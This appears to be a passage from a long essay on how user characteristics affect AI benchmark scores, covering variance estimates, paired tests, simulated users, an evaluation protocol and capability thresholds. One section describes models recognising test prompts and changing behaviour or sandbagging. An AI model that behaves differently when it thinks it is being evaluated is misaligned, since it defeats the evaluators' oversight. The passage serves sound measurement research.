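Suppose a model answers 500 questions once for each of ten simulated users, and the standard deviation of the ten scores is 1.5 percentage points. To find how much of that variation comes from the users, the evaluator needs to know how much the scores would vary by chance.

A question that the model gets right with probability $p$ has a chance variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 if the model is right half the time and zero if it is always right or always wrong. The average over many questions can be small, because models answer a lot of questions the same way every time. If the average is 0.04, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is

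$$\sqrt{0.04/500}\approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. Variances add but standard deviations don't, so the user part is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2-0.9^2}=1.2\ \text{points}$$

Many evaluators would miss the effect because they would estimate chance variation with the textbook formula for the error of a percentage. If the model's average score is 80%, that formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. This is more than the observed 1.5, so the users would seem to make no difference. The formula counts the difference between easy and hard questions as chance, but every user had the same questions. Of the formula's variance of 0.16, only 0.04 comes from inconsistency on the same question, and the other 0.12 comes from variation between questions. Keller and colleagues found a related problem in real tests, where the simple formula made the margins of error for accuracy on a fixed benchmark too wide.

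Reporting the range of scores would exaggerate the effect of the user. Ten scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points will typically span about 4.6 points from lowest to highest, but ten runs with no user would still span about 2.8 points. A range is therefore hard to interpret without repeated stateless runs for comparison. It also widens as more users are added, even if each one affects the score no more than before.

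The estimate of 1.2 points is also imprecise. If the scores follow a bell curve, ten users are enough to show that chance alone is an unlikely cause, but the 95% interval for the user part is about 0.5 to 2.6 points. With 100 users and the same observed spread, the interval would be about 1.0 to 1.5 points.

Some of the 1.2 points may reflect luck with particular questions rather than a general advantage or disadvantage. Suppose each user's description typically shifts the model's accuracy on a question by 20 percentage points, up or down, with no overall tendency. Over 500 questions, these shifts would produce a standard deviation of 20/√500, or 0.9 points, between users. The consistent part would then be √(1.2² − 0.9²), or about 0.8 points. To separate the two, the evaluator can split the questions randomly into halves and check whether the users who did better on one half also did better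 on the other, since a consistent advantage will appear in both.

Stateless runs may underestimate the chance variation in runs with a user, because a long chat history might make a model less certain and so less consistent. Doing at least two runs for each user avoids this problem, because the differences between them show how much that user's results vary by chance.

Much of what looks like individuality can be variation between repeated runs. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5-mini played survey respondents, each with 31 attributes. The attributes left some of the variation in the answers unexplained. When the researchers ran the same respondents again, variation between runs was about two-thirds as large as the unexplained part. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different samples.

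Finally, user variance does not measure an effect that all users share. If every chat history lowers the score by five points, the users will have similar scores, so the variance will be small. The evaluator has to compare the users' average score with a control to find the loss.

### What equal totals hide

Two users can get the same total from different questions. Suppose Maya and Tom each put 100 questions to a model and each get 80 right answers:

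| | Tom's answer right | Tom's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's answer right | 70 | 10 |
| Maya's answer wrong | 10 | 10 |

Tom and Maya have identical scores, but on 20 of the questions the model was right for only one of them. If the ten it got wrong only for Tom are all about medicine and the ten it got wrong only for Maya are all about law, the difference could matter a great deal to both of them.

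McNemar's test compares the number of questions on which each user did better than the other, ignoring those on which they had the same result. If the users made no difference, each would be equally likely to do better on any of the remaining questions. A split of 10 to 10 is what one would expect. If Maya had been ahead on 16 of the 20 questions and Tom on 4, their scores would have differed by 12 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.2% of the time.

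Pairing the two scores by question is better than treating them as independent, because it removes the differences in difficulty between questions. But the test detects a difference only when the disagreements go mostly one way. It finds nothing with 10 disagreements each way, just as it would with one each way. The evaluator therefore also has to report the disagreement rate, which here is 20%.

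She also needs to know how often two runs by the same user disagree. The chance that two runs of a question disagree is $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the chance variance. With the average variance of 0.04 from the earlier example, two runs by the same user would disagree on about 8 questions in 100. Maya and Tom disagreed on 20, which would rarely happen by chance, so the model does respond to them differently, even though neither has an overall advantage.

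A similar pattern appears in real data. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) describes a reading test in which 42 models answered as students of low, middle or high ability. On average, accuracy was only 0.56 percentage points higher in the high-ability role than in the low-ability one. Yet a model's answers differed between roles at a median rate of 23%. In some of these cases, both answers may have been wrong. The roles also described the model, not the person asking, so the size of the effect may not carry over to users. But the test does show that average scores can be close even when many individual answers differ.

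### Four ways to test the effect of the user

Evaluators mainly use four designs:

| Design | What it can establish | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many wordings | Whether a way of writing changes the score when the meaning stays the same | Low with software, higher with human writers and checkers | The rewriting changes the question |
| Persona test | Whether a description of the asker changes the score when the question stays the same | Low | The description is more obvious than the hints real users give |
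| Simulated conversations | How mistakes build up over several messages | Moderate, since each task takes many model calls | The simulated user behaves unlike a real one |
| Field test | How much answers vary in real use, from all causes together | High, since it needs real people and their accounts | Several causes act at once |

A field test can include only as many prompts as participants are willing to complete. Wang and colleagues settled on 13 because more people dropped out of longer surveys during their pilot tests. A persona test can easily cover thousands of questions, but its persona descriptions need as much care as the questions. Akpinar and colleagues asked for descriptions that varied in personal traits but not in language style, so that wording would not affect the comparison. However, each model wrote most of the descriptions it was then given, so a difference between two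 models could come partly from the descriptions. Giving every model the same descriptions would remove that possibility.

Combining designs can separate causes that one design mixes together. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model does worse in a dialect because it misreads the wording or because it treats the speaker differently. She can ask each question in standard English and in the dialect, with and without a sentence saying where the speaker comes from. If the dialect lowers the score and the added sentence has no effect in either version, misreading is the more likely cause. If the sentence lowers the score even in standard English, the model is also responding to who the speaker is. The test still isn't conclusive, because the dialect itself suggests who is speaking.

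Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in real use, then a larger test focused on the sources of variation that mattered in the pilot. In his safety example, using three wordings and three judges cut the margin of error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

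His results also show that the best design depends on the aim. When the aim was to estimate MMLU accuracy, repeating each question three times wasted most of the budget and produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a well-planned design. But an evaluator who wants to measure how much scores vary between users needs some repeats, because without them she can't separate differences between users from random variation.

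### How well simulated users match real ones

Two of the four designs use invented users instead of real ones, and field tests are too expensive to replace those designs. Wang and colleagues recommend including simulated users in benchmarks and using field data to check that they are realistic, and their own results show why this check is necessary.

They built simulated users in three ways: from a randomly chosen chat history, from a history relevant to the question, and from a written profile. On the medicine question for which real accounts produced all four options, only the written profiles came close to the same spread, and even they produced the right answer more often than real accounts did. The method also affected how large the user effect appeared on MMLU. With GPT-4o mini, random histories produced at least one new answer on 23% of the questions and profiles did so on 13%. With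 Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 25% and 22%. Testing with profiles alone would therefore have made GPT-4o mini seem much less sensitive to its users than Gemini, although the two models differed little when tested with random histories.

No single correction factor would fix this, because profiles exaggerated the variety of recommendations but understated the variety of answers about medicine.

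Simulated users can also miss problems that bother real ones. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers a person's interests from papers they choose, then writes reports to suit them. It did well in tests with simulated users and a language model as judge. In 90-minute interviews, 21 real users were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced, but they identified nine kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed. For example, some profiles overstated a person's expertise, and some suggestions for tailoring a report strayed from the question.

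Language models never predicted which outputs the real users would find satisfactory any better than a rule that always gives the most common verdict. This result concerns satisfaction with long reports, so it doesn't show that automatic marking fails on questions with short, known answers. But testing without real users is common. Of 31 papers on personalisation from a leading conference in 2025, Balepur and colleagues found only two that included tests with real end users.

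A simulated population could match how often people agree with each statement in a survey but still get individuals wrong, for example by giving everyone roughly the average answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) applies a stricter test, based on people who answered the same items twice. What a person's answers have in common both times reflects that person, and the rest is partly noise. A simulated individual gets credit only for predicting the part that reflects the person, and the paper concludes that richer personas fail to do this. The paper's simulated people answer questions rather than ask them, but the same standard would suit simulated users. A good simulated user should reproduce which questions the model gets wrong for a particular person, not just the average number of errors.

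### The evaluator as one more user

Like any user, an evaluator chooses how to word a prompt and what information to include. She usually has no chat history, states no occupation and writes in tidy standard English, so her score reflects how the system responds to one rather unusual user.

Adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose that switching to another reasonable wording would typically change a score by one percentage point, and that the margin from sampling 500 questions is 1.8 points. With 50,000 questions, the sampling margin falls to 0.18 points, but the wording still contributes one point. The evaluator would then report a narrow margin that leaves out the larger error from her choice of wording. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew.

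An evaluator can also try many prompts and report the best score, which makes her a more skilful user than most. If the scores of ten equally good prompts vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 1.5 points above the average. To avoid mistaking this luck for skill, she should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

Models sometimes detect that a prompt comes from an evaluator running a test, not an ordinary user. A question with four lettered options and no greeting looks like an exam, and an artificial emergency with suspiciously convenient details looks like a safety test. These features are user cues because they suggest that the asker is an evaluator. A model that detects them might take more care than usual or avoid behaviour it would show elsewhere. It might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers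 call sandbagging.

The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested and how much this changes its accuracy. If it recognises half the questions as test questions and is six points more accurate on them than it would otherwise have been, the test overstates its ordinary accuracy by three points. To measure the effect of recognition, an evaluator could rewrite the same questions as everyday requests, with and without a sentence saying that they come from a test. Comparing the exam format with the everyday requests would not isolate this effect, because the format may change the score for other reasons. If the added sentence doesn't change the score, the model may already have recognised the test, so the result would not prove that recognition has no effect.

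### A minimum protocol

In the call for comments on its draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". An evaluator who wants to make a claim about the effect of the user should at least do the following:

1. Choose questions whose right answer is the same for everyone, and decide before the test which users to compare and how large a gap would matter.
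2. Record the system and save all the text it received, including anything the service inserted.
3. Run the questions without a user several times, then again with irrelevant text of about the same length as the user descriptions or histories.
4. Use at least ten users, with several different descriptions for any trait of interest. Put the questions in at least two wordings, and run every combination at least twice. With 500 questions, this takes 20,000 answers, not counting the controls.
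5. Mark the answers without showing the marker who asked, count refusals separately from false answers, and have people check a sample.
6. Report the average difference from the controls and the standard deviation between users after removing chance, with a margin of error for each. If the range appears at all, give the range of the same number of stateless runs beside it.
7. For any two users or groups, report both directions of disagreement, the overall disagreement rate, and the rate between repeated runs for the same user.
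8. Before applying the result to real people, put some of the questions to a small group of them through their own accounts, and compare the results question by question with those of the simulated users.

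## What a single capability level can and cannot report

An evaluator who follows this protocol ends up with averages, spreads and disagreement rates for several kinds of user. Leaderboards and news reports usually give one score, and safety policies often give one word, such as "High". The argument against a single level runs as follows:

1. A capability level should describe the model alone.
2. A model's scores depend on who is using it.
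3. The user's effect can be larger than the gaps that people use to rank models.
4. Therefore, a single number misdescribes the model.

GPT-4o scored 11.6 percentage points lower when speakers of African American English reworded the questions, so scores can depend on the user. As with the chat histories, though, a ranking can change only if the loss differs between models. OpenAI's o1 lost only 2.6 points, so its lead over GPT-4o grew from 6 points in standard English to 15 in the dialect. If GPT-4o had instead led by less than 9 points in standard English, the same losses would have put o1 ahead.

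The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the number comes with no conditions attached. About 200 grams of sugar dissolve in 100 grams of water at room temperature, and more than twice as much dissolves near boiling point. Both figures are accurate because chemists state the temperature. A score can describe a model just as accurately if it comes with a description of the user. It becomes misleading when an evaluator measures it for one kind of user and readers apply it to everyone.

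### Capability as the best score anyone can get

A defender of the single level can reply that capability is what the best elicitation reveals, and that anything less is lost performance. Elicitation is an evaluator's use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* raises the question of whether, when machines fail in ways people don't, the failures reflect deep differences in capacity or are superficial. Much of GPT-4o's trouble with planning questions in the dialect was superficial, since an instruction to reason step by step recovered most of the lost points.

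This reply fits well with the philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, reliable success only has to be possible under some set of conditions. An evaluator comparing two models can therefore look for the best prompt for each, instead of giving both the same prompt, which might suit one and hamper the other.

The condition about trying rules out prompts that solve the task for the model. If a prompt states that the answer is 102 and then asks for 17 × 6, a reply of 102 is not evidence that the model can multiply. The evaluator can change the question to 17 × 7 and keep the same hint. If the model still replies 102, it was copying the hint.

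The reply is right that a low score for one group doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. But nobody can try every prompt, so the best score found so far is only a lower bound on the model's maximum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI uses its most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it still regards the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

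The bound can be far below the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard one. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness could have searched hard for better prompts and still reported a maximum that was far too low. A best score therefore depends partly on the evaluator's effort and equipment. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model may also fail a task it can do because nobody has yet found the right way to ask.

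A model's maximum performance is also a poor guide to what ordinary users get from it. In the British medical trial, people using the models named a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. The defender can attribute this loss to the users, and a model's ability to diagnose a condition indeed doesn't imply that a patient can get a diagnosis with its help. The reverse doesn't follow either. A model that can't prepare a company's accounts unaided might still help a bookkeeper finish them in half the time.

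If the same users ask two models the same questions, and one model's accuracy falls much further below its best score, the difference must come from the models rather than the users. How well a model handles unclear questions is as much a property of the model as its best score is, so even a capability level meant to describe only the model should report more than that score.

### A measure with no user in it

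Another way to keep a single level is to choose a measure that involves no user. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

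Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $n$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to word a question, so an evaluator's phrasing can't affect the result.

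InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two other problems with the measure. Laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

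A low perplexity also doesn't imply that a model serves everyone equally well. In the earlier example of text by experts and novices, even a perfect predictor, which has the lowest possible perplexity, gave worse answers to prompts that looked like a novice's. Altman and Brockman want the measure to help decide when developers need stronger safeguards. It may be useful for that, but a hospital couldn't use it to work out which model its patients would do better with.

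### When the ranking depends on the users

Consider two invented models that have taken the same test with the same users. These are their scores, in per cent:

| | Fluent writers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 70 |
| Model B | 79 | 78 |

An evaluator who writes fluent English and tests the models herself would put A five points ahead. For a service with a mixture of users, the result depends on the share of fluent writers, $p$:

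$$S_A=84p+70(1-p)=70+14p\qquad S_B=79p+78(1-p)=78+p$$

When 70% of users are fluent writers, A leads B by 79.8 to 78.7. When 50% are, B leads by 78.5 to 77. The two are level at about 62%. Whatever the mixture, A is better for fluent writers, whom both models serve best, and B is better for the other users.

The service also has to decide whether $p$ is a share of people or of questions. If half its users are fluent writers and they ask twice as many questions as the others, they account for two-thirds of the questions. A then leads by 79.3 to 78.7 when scores are averaged over questions, but B still leads by 78.5 to 77 when they are averaged over people. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore choose different models if one wants the most correct answers and the other wants to count each customer equally.

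Small errors in the scores can move the crossover a long way. If A's true score for the less fluent users were 72 instead of 70, the two models would tie when about 55% of users were fluent writers. A service near the crossover should treat the models as tied and choose on price or some other factor.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test items with similar conditions into "slices" and defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over one or more of them. A single failure doesn't count as a weakness, because the cause might be chance, an ambiguous question or a marking error. The paper uses weak slices to decide what training data a model needs. If an evaluator made the kind of user one of the conditions, A's developer would see that the model needed work on less fluent questions, which an average of 77 would hide.

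### Which figure suits which decision

Since no single summary of the scores serves every purpose, an evaluator should choose one to suit the decision:

| Decision | Figure to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone do serious harm with the model? | Best elicited score | Someone may later get a higher one |
| Will it be useful to a service's customers? | Average over a stated population | Gains for some users can hide losses for others |
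| Is it fair, or safe enough to give medical advice? | Score for the worst-served group | Chance can pick out the group |
| Which model should an organisation choose? | Scores for every group | Readers have to decide how to weigh them |

The average success rate across users is the wrong measure of a model's danger, because one successful attacker may be enough to cause the harm. If one user in a thousand can get a model to produce a working attack on a power grid, the model is dangerous even though the average success rate is only 0.1%. The average is the right measure of usefulness, since a technique that only one expert knows doesn't help the other 999 users.

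The score for the worst-served group matters most when a wrong answer can injure someone, but measurement error tends to make the lowest score too low. Suppose a model's true score is 80% for each of ten groups, and each measured score has a typical error of 1.5 points. The lowest measured score will be about 77.7% on average, even though no group is at a disadvantage. This average falls further as more groups are added, so the evaluator should test the apparent worst group again on new questions before reporting a problem.

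She should also report the score as well as the gap between groups. A model that scored 70% for everyone would have no gap and zero user variance, but nobody would be better off with it than with model A.

### Safety thresholds that name a user

Some official capability levels already specify a user. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, so the level describes how much difference the model makes to a particular kind of person. OpenAI's framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the help against what such a person could do with the tools available in 2021.

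A model reaches the Critical level in the same area by enabling an expert, rather than a novice, to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly distinguishes helping people with minimal expertise from helping highly skilled ones. Because the two levels can involve different users, a model could in principle meet the Critical description without meeting the High one, if it helped experts with new threats but gave advice too technical for a novice to follow.

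In AI self-improvement, the users are OpenAI's own staff. A model rates High if its effect is like giving every researcher there a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, defines the middle of its three cybersecurity tiers by the help a model gives to "small organizations".

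The Critical level in cybersecurity comes closest to describing a model alone. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". When a system can do the whole job, it matters less how well the user describes the problem and follows up. But someone still has to supply the goal, the tools and the access, and most people can use only the restricted version of Astra.

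OpenAI's threshold refers to a user, but the company begins with automated tests that don't include one. These tests use proxies, tasks that should indicate whether a model has reached the threshold. A model may spot a mistake in a written laboratory procedure, but a novice using it may still be unable to describe what had gone wrong at the bench or carry out the correction. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts that passing some tests doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold, although the tests can help rule it out. The company may follow them with more demanding studies, including laboratory work. A randomised trial such as the one with 153 novices measures something much closer to the definition of High.

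The best elicited score also usually overstates what a typical novice would get, because OpenAI tries to find out what a determined adversary could extract. That bias is sensible when the possible harm is mass death, but legitimate users may face restrictions because of a danger that few novices could bring about.

A level can also leave unclear how strong the evidence is. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had reached it but could not rule it out. "High" may therefore mean that evaluators demonstrated the capability, or only that they could not exclude it. The difference may not matter to someone deciding on safeguards, but it does to someone using the label to compare two models.

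The definitions may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late October, when another model met the Critical threshold, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the definition from the April 2025 version.

### Reporting results by group

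The practice of breaking down a model's results by group goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018). It proposed that developers publish a standard document with each model, describing its intended use and how well it works for different cultural, demographic and other groups. It cited medicine as a precedent. Some drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and the US Food and Drug Administration came to require trial results by age, race and gender.

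*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections of a model card, one of which gives quantitative results for each relevant factor and for combinations of factors. The combinations matter because averages for single factors can hide a low score. On science questions that followed the four matched biographies, Claude 3 Opus averaged 82.1% for the two Iranian biographies and 80.5% for the two less educated ones. A card with only those averages would not have shown its score of 69.3% for the less educated Iranian.

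Mitchell and colleagues gave two example model cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. For the smile detector, the groups that matter are those of the people photographed. A chatbot's card would also need to cover differences among the people using it, including ones that a demographic table can miss, such as fluency, knowledge of the subject and whether memory is on.

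Developers already report some of these conditions. Anthropic's system card gives separate results for Fable and Mythos. OpenAI requires a new assessment if the earlier capability report no longer reasonably applies after a change in how it offers a model. Its examples include letting customers train the model further and adding significant new features. A memory feature could require a new assessment, but only if it could plausibly take the model over a dangerous threshold, not if it just made answers slightly worse for some users.

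### Whether profiles are too complex to use

A full profile can quickly become unmanageable. Five levels of fluency, three levels of subject knowledge, four access tiers, and memory on or off make 120 combinations. With 500 questions for each, the evaluator needs 60,000 answers before she repeats anything. About six of the combinations would fall outside a 95% margin of error by chance alone, so a reader looking for troubling differences would probably find some that aren't real.

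A single number is enough for some purposes. No user effect measured so far is large enough to close the gap between o3 and Astra on ARC-AGI-2. A company cutting a list of 50 models to five can also start with average scores, as long as it doesn't treat differences of a point or two as meaningful. It needs more detailed results to choose among the five.

Evaluators can make those details manageable by reporting them alongside an overall figure. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives each system an overall figure and an estimate, with its uncertainty, for each of eight capabilities. An employer can start with the overall figure and check the estimate for a particular capability when a job depends on it. The paper doesn't divide results by user, but the same layout would work for a few kinds of user. A pilot like the one Messing recommends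 can show which kinds to include.

The paper also compares ways of combining capabilities. One lets a strength make up for a weakness, while in others the result depends more on the weakest capability. Evaluators face the same choice when they combine results across users. An average lets good results for fluent writers make up for bad results for everyone else, but the lowest score does not.

More seriously, developers could choose the user population that makes their model look best. Model A's developer would prefer to assume that 70% of users are fluent, and model B's would prefer 50%. Choosing the population before the test would prevent this, and publishing the score for each group would let readers substitute their own figures. In the example, a buyer needs only the four scores and an estimate of $p$ to check the ranking.

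A capability statement can fit the essential information into one paragraph. This one describes the invented model A:

> An outside laboratory tested the March version of model A through its API on 500 factual questions about common medicines, with medium reasoning effort and with memory and web search off. The model answered 84% correctly for fluent writers of English and 70% for other users, each with a margin of error of two points. For a service that receives 60% of its questions from fluent writers, the expected average is 78.4%. The model scored lowest, at 66%, for beginners in English, and a second set of questions gave a similar result. It refused 2% of questions from fluent writers and 6% from other users, which count as failures. The best of 20 prompts, which the laboratory chose on separate questions, raised the score to 90%, and a better prompt might raise it further. The laboratory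 did not test the chat app, conversations of more than one message, or accounts belonging to people under 18.
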